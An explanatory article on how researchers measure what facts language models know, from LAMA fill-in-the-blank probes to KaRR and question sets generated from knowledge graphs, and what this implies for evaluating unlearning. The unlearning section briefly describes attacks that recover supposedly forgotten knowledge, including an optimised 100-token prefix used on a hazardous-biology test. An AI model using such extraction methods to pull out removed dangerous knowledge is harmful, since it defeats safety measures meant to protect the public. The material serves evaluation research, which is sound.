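# Measuring what facts a language model knows, and using the result to judge unlearning

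## What it means for a language model to know a fact

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. After training on very large collections of text, it can name capital cities, authors and birth years without looking them up. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it comes from the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They measure it partly to find out how far to trust a model's answers. A newer use is judging unlearning, the attempt by some developers to make a trained model lose particular knowledge. Showing that a model has lost a fact requires first showing that it had the fact.

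Many of the tests start from a fact triple, which is a fact written as a subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A knowledge graph, such as Wikidata, is a database of these triples that gives a tester thousands of facts along with the right answers. The tester can turn the example triple into the question "What is the capital of France?", which is a closed-book question if the model must answer it without a search engine or any documents. "Paris" is correct, "Lyon" is wrong, and "I don't know" is an abstention. A careful tester counts abstentions separately from wrong answers, because an abstention doesn't show whether the model has the fact. The form of the question also sets the chance level, which is the score that guessing alone would earn. It is close to zero for an open question, 25% for a choice between four cities, and 50% for a yes-or-no question such as "Is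 Paris the capital of France?".

### How facts get into the weights

During pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, each step adjusts the model's weights so that the words of the training passages become slightly more probable. No step stores a fact as a record. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how this process works for individual facts. They used GPT-4 to write passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and added them to the pretraining of OLMo, an open model whose makers publish its training data and intermediate versions. In one condition, they trained the model on the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart. The probability of the correct words jumped each time, then fell as the model trained on other text. The model acquired the fact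 as the remainders of these jumps added up. The researchers think this also explains why models do badly on rare facts, since the gains fade between one mention and the next.

This everyday forgetting goes on throughout pretraining. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model with about a billion weights every 20,000 steps and found that it kept gaining some facts and losing others, with the largest share of gains in the final part of training. Varied wording matters as well as repetition. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which a model could answer questions about a fact after fine-tuning (a shorter, later round of training) only if pretraining had presented the fact in several different sentences.

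A language model can know a fact when asked in one format but not in another, unlike a database, in which every query about the capital of France goes to the same entry. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed 230 facts through 105 saved versions of an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, testing each fact in six formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank, four-option multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If every format drew on one shared entry, a model that had learned a fact in one format should also know it in any other format it could already handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that allowed a test, it did not. The share depends on how strict the threshold for knowing a fact is (for a larger model it dropped to 33.5% at the strictest setting), but it stayed well above zero.

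They also looked inside some older models for the components behind each pairing of fact and format. In one model, tested on countries' official languages, switching off a small set of components cut accuracy in the targeted format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. So an unlearning method that works on one format may leave the fact intact in another, and a tester can't simply look up facts in the weights as if they were stored in a table. The tester has to infer what the model knows from its answers or from its internal states, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer.

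### Four meanings of "the model knows this"

In the loosest sense, a model knows a fact if it answers one question about it correctly. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, find this standard in much of the research, where one correctly completed sentence is enough. But a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". It is hard to say whether such a model knows the capital of Germany.

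A stricter tester requires the right answer to every rewording of a question, so that a model can't pass because one phrasing happened to suit it. The tester still has to decide which rewordings to include. Fierro and colleagues go further and ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. They asked 100 philosophers and computer scientists questions of this kind, and the two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge.

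Both of these senses depend only on the answer the model gives. But a model writes its answer piece by piece, and choosing the most likely piece at one step can lead to a wrong answer even when the model assigns a higher probability to the right one. In a further sense, a model knows a fact if it ranks the right answer above the wrong ones, such as Paris above Lyon, Marseille and London. A multiple-choice question is a rough test of this. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) formally scores it as the share of right-and-wrong answer pairs in which the model ranks the right answer higher.

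Recognising an answer seems to be easier than producing one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts and tested them as they learned. The models consistently learned to judge a proposed answer before they could produce it themselves, and for a time they judged answers well above chance but produced almost none correctly. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined much more slowly.

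In the last sense, a model knows a fact if its weights store it, even if no question in the test brings it out. Researchers call this storage *encoding* and producing the fact *recall*. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) centres on this distinction. Nobody can observe encoding directly, so each study needs a stand-in for it. One option is to give the model the original passage up to the missing word. Another is a probing classifier, a small model trained to read information from the larger model's internal states.

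These senses give different counts of known facts for the same model, sometimes very different ones. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught two copies of a small model the capitals of invented countries. The copies differed only in how an earlier round of training had presented other capitals. One copy had seen those facts as plain statements, and the other had seen them in five forms, including questions and dialogue. Both then learned the new capitals from identical plain statements. The table shows the share of new capitals that each copy produced correctly for five of the eight test wordings.

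| Wording | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

A tester who asks the statements-only copy one question, and happens to choose the wording in the top row, will report that it knows practically every capital, while a tester who requires a correct answer to every wording will report that it knows none. The copy had the capitals even when it failed to give them in answer to the bottom wording. Replacing the internal state that the bottom wording produces just before the answer with the one that the top wording produces raised accuracy on the bottom wording from zero to 96.3%. A random state of the same size had no such effect.

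This model had 410 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, but much larger models show the same kind of gap. Calderon and colleagues count 95–98% of their test facts as encoded in frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, though these models fail to recall 26–34% of the facts directly. Which count to use depends on its purpose. Someone who relies on a model's answers should care whether it recalls a fact under every wording, while someone who wants to remove a dangerous fact should care whether the model still stores it, because other people will search for a wording that retrieves it.

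### Unlearning and the model that never learned

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The forget set is the facts or texts to remove, and the retain set is those to keep. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite privacy law as a motive, since Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and similar laws in Britain and California let people request the deletion of their personal data. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, add the need to address copyright claims against developers who trained on protected works and to remove knowledge that could help someone do serious harm.

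The simplest method is gradient ascent, which Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, brought to language models. Their concern was privacy: a year earlier the chatbot Iruda had given out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers, and a lawsuit followed. For a text made of the pieces x₁ to x_T, ordinary training computes a loss,

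L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T−1)],

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the piece that really comes next. The loss is small when the model predicts the text well, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. Gradient ascent computes the same loss on the forget set and moves the weights the opposite way. Applied to "The capital of France is Paris", it makes "Paris" a less likely continuation, but it also pushes down "capital" and "of", which nobody wanted to remove. Qiu and colleagues name these irrelevant words as a reason why the method often damages a model's general ability. The 2022 experiments, on models of up to 2.7 billion weights, showed little damage from small batches of text and substantial damage from trying to forget many texts at once.

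Under the 2022 paper's rule, a text counts as forgotten once the model reproduces it no better than it reproduces, on average, text that was not in its training data. The rule covers only the reproduction of exact wording, so a model could satisfy it and still answer a question about the content.

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) defend a more demanding standard. Unlearning succeeds if the unlearned model is indistinguishable, or differs by no more than a stated tolerance, from a reference model trained from scratch on all the training data D except the forget set F. (Because training involves chance, the comparison is strictly between the ranges of models that the two procedures would produce.) This standard is appealing because the reference model shows how a model behaves without training on the forget set. A model trained on no text about a novelist may still guess her language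 from her name and get part of an answer right, so a score of zero is the wrong target. A model that refuses every question about her would score zero but behave very differently from the reference model.

Almost nobody can make this comparison for a large model. Retraining costs too much and, as Qiu and colleagues note, outside auditors usually cannot get the training data. For a well-known fact, someone would also have to find every document that states or implies it. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has forgotten the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France.

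Testers usually put the same questions to the original model and the unlearned model, and use the original model's score as the baseline. Anyone with access to both models can easily run this comparison, but it measures a change in score and doesn't show how close the unlearned model has come to real ignorance. The comparison is also limited by its baseline. A question that the original model could not answer cannot show that the unlearned model forgot something, and if the baseline used only one wording, the comparison covers only that wording.

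### Three explanations of a lower score

Suppose the original model answers 90 of 100 closed-book questions correctly and the unlearned model answers 20. The facts behind the lost answers may be gone from the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classes this as the strongest level of unlearning, in which neither the outputs nor the internal states contain information from the removed data. The only evidence for it is that testers have tried many ways to extract the fact and failed, so how confident they can be depends on how good their attempts were.

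The fact may also still be there but be harder to reach, as the invented capitals were for one of the two copies above. For example, after Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models stopped giving the old answer but still judged it correct when asked. Yoon and colleagues list studies in which "forgotten" material came back after a paraphrase, a question in another language or a little extra training. In one of these studies, rounding off the weights to save memory brought it back.

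A recovered answer is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, however, because the recovery method can itself supply the fact. Feng and colleagues examined an attack that searches by computer for a string of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that draws out correct answers when placed before each question. They calculate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits of information, enough to hold the correct answers it drew out on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, which amount to about 1,430 bits. They also built a string using a copy of a model that they had trained on the test's questions. Placing this string before the questions raised the accuracy of the ordinary model, which had no such training, from 39.9% to 53.8%. Researchers should therefore credit a recovery to leftover knowledge only if the same attack fails on a model that never had the facts.

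The remaining explanation is that the model has stopped answering. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a family of methods that train the model to refuse questions about the forget set. *DUET* (2026), which presents another method for teaching a model to refuse, notes that it is difficult to tell whether a refusing model still has the knowledge. Counting abstentions separately helps, because 70 new refusals and 70 new wrong answers would otherwise produce the same fall from 90 to 20. But a model that had lost the facts might also say "I don't know", so a tester can also offer four options and require a choice. If the score then rises well above 25%, the model still has some information that helps it identify the right answer. A score far below 25% also suggests this, at least when the tester shuffles the options, because a model that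 picks the right city only 5% of the time must have some way of telling which one to avoid.

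## Fill-in-the-blank tests: LAMA and the effect of wording

Google trained BERT to restore hidden words in a text from the words on either side. BERT was the best known of many leading language models in 2019 that were not built to answer questions, so the natural way to test it for facts was to give it a sentence with a gap. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced LAMA (Language Model Analysis), the test that later work started from. For each relation in a knowledge graph, they wrote one template by hand, such as "X was born in Y". They then filled in the subject and left the object blank, so the triple (Dante, born in, Florence) became "Dante was born in ___".

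The model assigns a probability to every word on a fixed list of about 21,000 and earns a point only if the correct word gets the highest probability. The list contains only words in every tested model's vocabulary, so that no model has an easier choice than another. Every answer must be a single item on the list, which excludes multi-word answers such as "New York". The scoring is strict enough that BERT-large, the larger of the two BERT models, got no point for completing "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs" instead of "dog".

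LAMA draws its facts from four sources. The table shows BERT-large's score on each source, next to the score from always giving the most common answer for the relation. A Monash University study later reused LAMA's facts.

| Source | Kind of fact | Number of facts | Most common answer | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | Births and deaths, from Wikipedia | 5,527 | 4.4% | 10.5% |
| T-REx | Wikidata triples in 41 relations | 34,039 | 22.0% | 32.3% |
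| ConceptNet | Common sense, such as "Ravens can fly" | 11,458 | 4.8% | 19.2% |
| SQuAD | Quiz-like questions rewritten with a gap | 305 | – | 17.4% |

Later researchers mostly used the T-REx part, and all the LAMA scores below refer to it. BERT-large's accuracy on this part varied widely between relations. It got 74.5% on the two relations that pair each subject with one object (a country's capital, and the reverse), but only 24.3% on relations with many possible objects, such as shared borders. For comparison, Petroni and colleagues ran a conventional program that extracts triples from text. They gave it the Wikipedia sentences that state the test facts, along with generous help in matching names. It scored 33.8%, slightly above the average for BERT-large, which answered without looking anything up.

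The LAMA paper calls its scores a lower bound on what the models know. For some relations, another template worked better, so a wrong answer might be due to the template. The paper defends using a single template by comparing the model to a database, which returns nothing to a user who asks for "is-working-for" when the relation is stored as "works-for". On this view, a model knows at least the facts it gets right, and better templates can only show that it knows more.

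That reading assumes that a model answers correctly only when it has the fact. The table gives some reason to doubt this, since always naming the most common answer scores 22.0% on T-REx. Petroni and colleagues also noted that BERT might do well merely because it had learned which names tend to occur together.

### Searching for better wordings

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, accepted the lower bound and tried to raise it. They collected candidate wordings by finding Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known triple and keeping the words that link them. They also paraphrased existing templates by translating them into German and back. They then tested the candidates on a separate set of triples, none of them in LAMA, and kept the wordings that produced the most correct answers.

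With the best single wording for each relation, the accuracy of the smaller model, BERT-base, rose from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of many wordings raised it to 39.6%. BERT-large rose from 32.3% to 39.4% with single wordings and to 43.9% with a combination. Just changing "plays in" to "plays at" in a template about players' positions added 23.2 percentage points for that relation. Replacing "x is affiliated with the y religion" with "x who converted to y" added 60 points for the religion relation.

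Jiang and colleagues also measured the share of facts that a model got right under at least one of their wordings. It was 52.6% for BERT-base and 56.1% for BERT-large. This share is a less reliable lower bound than the others, because a model that is only guessing gets dozens of chances to hit the right word.

Rewording a prompt can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) measured how often models give the same answer when the wording changes. Their dataset, ParaRel, contains 328 templates for 38 relations, and experts checked that the templates for each relation mean the same thing. A relation with n templates gives n(n−1)/2 pairs, and a model's consistency is the share of pairs on which it gives the same answer, right or wrong. They made the task easier than LAMA by letting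 the model choose only among objects that occur with the relation, so it could only fill a birthplace blank with a place.

Even so, BERT-large, the most consistent of the seven models compared, gave the same answer on only 61.1% of pairs. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with "Amsterdam", but its answer for the Dutch statesman changed to "Madagascar" when the template was "is native to", and to "Luxembourg" with a third wording.

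The number of facts that BERT-large knows therefore depends heavily on the rule for counting them. It was right on 48.1% of the ParaRel facts with LAMA's own template, 65.7% if one successful template is enough, and 29.5% if every template must succeed. Even the strictest rule does not screen out guessing. Elazar and colleagues found that a program that always names the most common object would get 23.1% under that rule, because its answer never changes with the wording.

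They also trained BERT-base further on three relations to give matching answers to paraphrases. On 25 other relations, the share of facts it got right under every template rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. Since the extra training did not cover those relations, BERT-base had probably already encoded some of these facts but could not produce them under every wording. But more than half of the gain appeared even when they dropped the matching requirement and trained the model only to fill gaps in such templates.

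### Right answers without the facts

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, checked whether searching for wordings with the help of known triples is harmless when the test uses different ones. It seems to be, since learning that Dante was born in Florence should not help anyone say where John Donne was born. They first built a stronger search method, OptiPrompt. A language model first turns each word of its input into a list of numbers, and OptiPrompt adjusts these numbers directly, instead of choosing words, until the model answers as many training triples as possible. It raised BERT-base's score to 48.6%, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for strings of real words.

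They then measured how many LAMA facts someone could predict from the training triples alone, without a language model. Always naming the most common object in the training triples predicted 17.3% of the facts correctly. A simple program that also used the words in the subject's name predicted 24.6%. It learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

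They tested whether a prompt (the text, or here the numbers, placed around the subject) can exploit such patterns by running the searches on a network with BERT's design but random weights. This network had never learned from any text, so any right answers had to come from the training triples used to find the prompt. OptiPrompt still got some right answers, mostly by finding a prompt that produced the relation's most common object for any subject. AutoPrompt got none from the fully random network, but it got some when only the numbers representing the words were random. With the trained BERT, AutoPrompt's wording for the positions people held was "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", which produced the answer "bishop" for every person in the test.

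Zhong and colleagues used these controls to split LAMA into easy and hard facts. The easy set contains the 10,546 facts that the simple program or a partly or fully randomised BERT could predict after training on the same triples. The hard set contains the other 23,493.

| Wording | Easy facts | Hard facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA's templates | 41.5% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues' best single wordings | 47.0% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
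| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% | 48.6% |

AutoPrompt scores 11.1 points higher than LAMA's templates overall but only 2.4 points higher on the hard facts, so most of its advantage could come from patterns in the training triples. OptiPrompt gains 8.7 points on the hard facts, which suggests that it also retrieves facts that BERT had encoded but the templates missed. This is uncertain, because some hard facts may follow from patterns that the controls did not detect.

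A wording can favour the right answers even if nobody has tuned it. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced WIKI-UNI, a test that uses LAMA's 41 relations but makes each possible answer to a relation occur equally often. With the hand-written templates, BERT-large scored 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. Its predictions hardly adapted to the new questions. On average, the five words it predicted most often for a relation made up 52% of its predictions, although the five most common right answers covered less than 8% of the questions.

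They then blanked out the subject as well, leaving sentences such as "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the predictions for these sentences correlated above 0.6 with those for sentences that named the subject. The template alone produces a ranking of likely birthplaces, and adding a person's name shifts that ranking only moderately. Cao and colleagues call this guided guessing. The correlation is stronger evidence of it than the fall in the score, which may also have happened because a test that evens out the answers contains more rare ones, and BERT may know less about those.

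Guided guessing also explains some odd results of the prompt searches. On people's places of work, "X used to work in Y" scored 11.0%, while "X was born in Y" scored 40.3%. The second template is about birthplaces, but the cities it favours are also common answers to the question about work. Cao and colleagues tested this more broadly by measuring the KL divergence between the answers a template favours with no subject and the right answers in LAMA. The divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It averaged 12.27 for hand-written templates, 10.40 for those mined from Wikipedia and 10.27 for AutoPrompt's. Scores rose as the divergence fell, from 30.4% for the hand-written templates to 39.5% for the mined ones and 40.4% for AutoPrompt's.

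### KaRR: comparing the answer with chance

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, designed a score called the Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio (KaRR) to deal with both wording and guessing. It averages over many wordings and then divides by the probability that the model would give the answer anyway. In statistics, a risk ratio compares how often something happens in groups with and without some exposure.

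Take a fact with subject s, relation r and object o. The first quantity is the probability that the model produces the object when the text gives both the subject and the relation:

P(o | s, r) = Σ P(w | s, r) × [P(o₁ | w) + P(o₂ | w) + …].

The sum runs over the wordings w, each of which combines a name for the subject with a template for the relation. The terms in brackets are the probabilities of the object's names, such as "playwright" and "dramatist". The factor in front is the wording's weight. Dong and colleagues estimate this weight from the probability that the model gives to the wording itself.

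KaRR compares this with two kinds of chance. P(o | s) is the probability of the object when the text names the subject but leaves the relation open, and P(o | r) is its probability when the text gives the relation but leaves the subject open. The score is the geometric mean of the two ratios:

KaRR = √[ P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) ].

In practice they estimate each chance probability from a small sample, by default four alternative relations or subjects.

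Suppose the fact is that Shakespeare's occupation was playwright, and there are three wordings with these invented figures.

| Wording | Weight | Probability of "playwright" or "dramatist" |
|---|---|---|
| William Shakespeare worked as a | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Shakespeare's occupation was | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| The job of the Swan of Avon was | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The weighted average is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.35. Suppose the average probability of "playwright" is 0.01 after sentences about Shakespeare with other relations, such as "Shakespeare married a", and 0.02 after sentences about other people's jobs, such as "Thomas Edison worked as a". Dividing 0.35 by each of these gives ratios of 35 and 17.5, and KaRR is √(35 × 17.5), or about 24.7. Dong and colleagues count a fact as known if its score exceeds 22, so they would count this one as known.

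Suppose the model gives "French" a probability of 0.7 as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, 0.5 as the native language of people in general, and 0.01 in sentences about Marais that express other relations. LAMA would count the answer as correct. But the ratios are 1.4 and 70, so KaRR is only 9.9, and the answer counts as mostly a guess under that method.

The threshold of 22 can reject a fact the model knows if the answer is a common one. If the model were completely certain that Marais's native language was French, the ratios would be 2 and 100 and the KaRR score 14.1, too low to count. The threshold can also accept an answer the model would hardly ever produce. An object with a probability of 2% scores 40 if both chance probabilities are 0.05%. Dong and colleagues chose 22 so that the share of facts that GPT2-XL, an older model, was counted as knowing would match the share that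 human judges accepted on a sample of 200.

A model's overall score is the share of 10,691 facts, from 600 relations, that pass the threshold. OPT, with 175 billion weights, scored highest of the 20 models, at 23.1%. Scores rose with size within a family. The LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 65 billion weights scored 12.4%, 13.9% and 14.6%. Further training to follow instructions had mixed effects. Of two models made this way from the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, Alpaca scored 8.2% and Vicuna 19.5%.

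To check the method, annotators wrote their own prompts for 410 facts, refining them until GPT2-XL gave the right kind of answer, and other annotators rated the answers. KaRR's ranking of the facts correlated with the human ratings at 0.43 (on Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), compared with 0.17 for LAMA's. Averaging the answer's probability over several of the same wordings gave 0.32, so KaRR's comparison with chance seems to improve agreement with the human ratings.

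Another check replaced right answers with common wrong ones. KaRR counted 1.9% of these false facts as known and LAMA counted 3.8%, but plain averaging counted none. All of these checks used GPT2-XL, the model used to set the threshold of 22, so there is less evidence that this threshold is right for the other 19 models. KaRR also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

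### Fixed wordings and fitted ones

Newer models may be less sensitive to phrasing. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 13 such models. But *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing only the wrong options on a multiple-choice school science test cut accuracy by about 12–13% in models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and that frontier models were sensitive to phrasing too.

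A single template fixed in advance understates what the model knows. Tuning the wording until the model gives the right answers avoids this, but the tuned prompt may itself supply those answers, either by carrying information from the training triples or by favouring answers that are common in the test. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of these methods, describes it as unclear whether optimised prompts score better because they leak knowledge into the model.

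Running the same search on a network with random weights gives a rough estimate of how many answers the tuning can supply. The estimate may be too low because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, prompts are harder to optimise for a random network than for a trained one.

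## Questions generated from a knowledge graph: the Monash study

People use chatbots by asking them questions, so filling gaps in sentences, as in LAMA, suits chatbots less well as a test than it suited BERT. Luo, Vu and colleagues at Monash University in Australia therefore turned triples into several types of question and put them to ChatGPT and seven open models (*Systematic Assessment of Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, 2023). They generated new questions because existing question sets cover few specialised subjects and models may have seen them in training.

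The Monash researchers wanted the questions to be valid, meaning that each has a unique answer, or at least an answer that a tester can check. For coverage, they used every triple in a graph instead of a sample. For diversity, they varied the format and difficulty of the questions.

The triple (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii) is turned into eight versions, which differ in format and wording. The true-false format uses the statement "The birth place of Barack Obama is Hawaii" and a false statement in which a randomly chosen wrong entity replaces Hawaii. The multiple-choice format offers Hawaii and three random wrong entities, either after a sentence with a gap or after a question such as "Where was Barack Obama born?". The short-answer format uses the same gapped sentence or question without the options. The statements and gapped sentences come from either a hand-written template or GPT-3.5,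 the model then behind ChatGPT, while GPT-3.5 alone writes the questions.

Two of the four knowledge graphs, Google-RE and T-REx, came from LAMA. WikiBio has 17,582 biomedical triples from Wikidata, which record facts such as which drug treats which condition, and UMLS has 64,305 from a medical database that specialists built. A short-answer question asks for all of a subject's correct objects, so WikiBio's triples produced only 7,391 short-answer questions.

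### Scoring answers and abstentions

Some models explain their answers at length, so Luo and colleagues used a fuzzy match instead of an exact one. It accepts any answer that contains the reference answer or is contained in it. If the reference is "Hawaii", this rightly accepts "He was born in Hawaii", but it would also accept "either Kenya or Hawaii" and reject "Honolulu", which is correct and more precise. It would also give full credit for "1961" when the reference is "4 August 1961". The method favours models that write long answers, because these are more likely to include the right words.

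They counted abstentions separately. In true-false questions, the prompt told the model to reply "unknown" if it didn't know. The other prompts did not offer this choice, and a program searched the replies for phrases such as "I am sorry". The scores are

precision P = correct / (correct + incorrect)

recall R = correct / (correct + incorrect + abstained)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Recall here is the statistical term for the share of all questions that the model gets right, not the act of recalling an encoded fact.

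Suppose model A answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 40. Its precision is 40/60, or 0.67, its recall is 0.40, and its F1 is 0.50. Model B never abstains and gets 45 right and 55 wrong, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.45. A scores higher although B gives five more correct answers. Combining the formulas shows why:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + 2 × incorrect + abstained).

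A wrong answer adds twice as much to the denominator of F1 as an abstention does, but guessing can still raise the score. If A had guessed on its 40 unanswered questions and got ten right, its F1 would have stayed at 0.50. If it had got more than ten right, its F1 would have risen.

F1 makes sense for comparing chatbots, since a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer, but it can hide the effect of unlearning. Suppose an unlearning method turns B's 55 wrong answers into refusals and leaves its 45 right answers unchanged. B's F1 rises from 0.45 to 0.62. If B then refuses 20 of the questions it used to get right, its F1 falls to 0.40, only slightly below the original 0.45. Separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals would show both changes.

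Abstention also depends on the prompt. FLAN-T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion weights, abstained on about 73% of the template-based true-false statements from Google-RE, where the prompt offered "unknown" as an answer. It never abstained on the multiple-choice questions about the same facts. FLAN-T5-XL had higher average precision than FLAN-Alpaca, a further-trained version of the same model (42.7% compared with 34.9%), but a lower F1 (30.6% compared with 34.9%).

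### One set of facts, eight scores

These are ChatGPT's results on Google-RE, the set of facts about births and deaths. The share of abstentions can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Version | Precision | Abstentions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-false, template | 77.0% | 27% | 65.1% |
| True-false, GPT-3.5 | 77.4% | 23% | 67.2% |
| Multiple choice, gap, template | 60.9% | 37% | 47.3% |
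| Multiple choice, gap, GPT-3.5 | 63.8% | 29% | 53.2% |
| Multiple choice, question | 50.6% | 16% | 46.4% |
| Short answer, gap, template | 5.1% | 72% | 2.2% |
| Short answer, gap, GPT-3.5 | 2.5% | 68% | 1.2% |
| Short answer, question | 19.6% | 90% | 3.6% |

Guessing explains part of the difference between formats. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest, it gets k + (1 − k)/2 of the true-false questions right. A precision of 77% then corresponds to knowing about 54% of the facts it answered about. The same correction for four options turns the multiple-choice results into 34% to 52%, which narrows the gap between the two formats. Guessing can't explain the drop to between 2% and 20% on short-answer questions. ChatGPT had to produce a date or place itself on these questions and usually declined, so its 19.6% precision rests on only about 560 replies to 5,506 questions.

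The random wrong entities probably make the first two formats too easy. A model can reject the claim that Obama's birthplace is a date without knowing anything about Obama. This may also explain some of the differences in scores between graphs. ChatGPT's average F1 was 74.0% on T-REx, 62.7% on WikiBio, 49.0% on UMLS and 35.8% on Google-RE. Luo and colleagues suggest that Google-RE is hard because dates and places have so many possible answers, but ChatGPT's F1 on the template multiple-choice questions, which always have four options, also fell from 90.3% on T-REx to 47.3% on Google-RE. T-REx covers dozens of relations, so a random wrong option is more likely to be the wrong type of entity. Google-RE may also contain more people whom few training texts mention.

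Having GPT-3.5 write the questions made little difference on Google-RE but a large difference elsewhere. On UMLS, T5-XL, an older Google model not trained to follow instructions, had an F1 of 1.6% on the short-answer templates and 34.3% on GPT-3.5's fill-in-the-blank sentences. One possible reason is that GPT-3.5 saw the whole triple when writing and sometimes left the answer, or a strong hint, in the sentence. Luo and colleagues checked the generated sentences by measuring their similarity to the templates, which would not detect such leaks.

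These results are from 2023, and the team left out GPT-4 because of its cost. Format still affects newer models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2, and found that they scored 9.2 points higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, when the questions were multiple choice rather than open-answer. On a small set of factual questions about AI, it found no significant difference. True-false questions are not always the easiest. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), recent models averaged about 94% on multiple choice and 87.5% on true-false. The two formats used different questions, though, so the true-false ones may have been harder.

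### Misleading context

Luo and colleagues also put relevant, irrelevant or false text before the Google-RE questions. The relevant text was the paragraph that the fact came from. It raised every model's score considerably, which is unsurprising because the paragraph usually contained the answer. The irrelevant text was a paragraph about an unrelated fact. The false text gave a random wrong entity in place of the right answer.

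Both the irrelevant and the false text lowered scores, even though the prompt told the models to answer from real-world facts. The text did not change the weights, so the models' parametric knowledge stayed the same. A tester who compares an original model with an unlearned one therefore has to keep both the question and the surrounding text the same.

### Three models with the same pretraining

Meta's LLaMA-7B had only been through pretraining. Other developers made Alpaca and Vicuna by training it further on examples of instructions and responses, a step known as instruction tuning. On Google-RE, LLaMA-7B's average F1 across the eight versions was 2.07%, Alpaca's was 32.56% and Vicuna's was 22.86%. Alpaca's score was about sixteen times that of the model it came from, which suggests that F1 does not simply measure how many facts a model stores.

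LLaMA-7B got about 1% of the true-false statements right, so it usually can't have been choosing between "correct" and "incorrect". Luo and colleagues attribute this to a failure to follow instructions. A score far below chance is evidence of hidden knowledge only if the model is picking one of the options.

A program that guessed at random but always replied in the requested format would average 50% on the two true-false versions, 25% on the three multiple-choice versions and about zero on the three short-answer versions, or about 22% overall. Vicuna's average is hardly higher, so the difference between LLaMA-7B and Vicuna could come almost entirely from learning to reply in the requested format.

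T-REx, where all three models scored higher, shows which formats produce the gap. These are the F1 scores for four of the eight versions.

| Version | LLaMA-7B | Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-false, template | 2.1% | 67.0% | 56.5% |
| Multiple choice, question | 4.4% | 73.5% | 46.7% |
| Short answer, question | 0.2% | 57.3% | 48.6% |
| Short answer, gap, template | 31.7% | 45.4% | 34.5% |

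LLaMA-7B comes within three points of Vicuna in the last row, where the format is closest to completing ordinary text. Fuzzy matching may inflate its score there if it wrote long replies. Its developers had also obtained far more facts from it. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues report in *LLaMA* that it answered 50% of the closed-book questions in TriviaQA, a large quiz collection.

The ranking of LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna also depends on the measure. KaRR, which doesn't require a model to follow instructions, ranked Vicuna first, LLaMA second and Alpaca last among their 13-billion-weight versions. Dong and colleagues suggest that Vicuna gained knowledge from training on the output of a more knowledgeable model.

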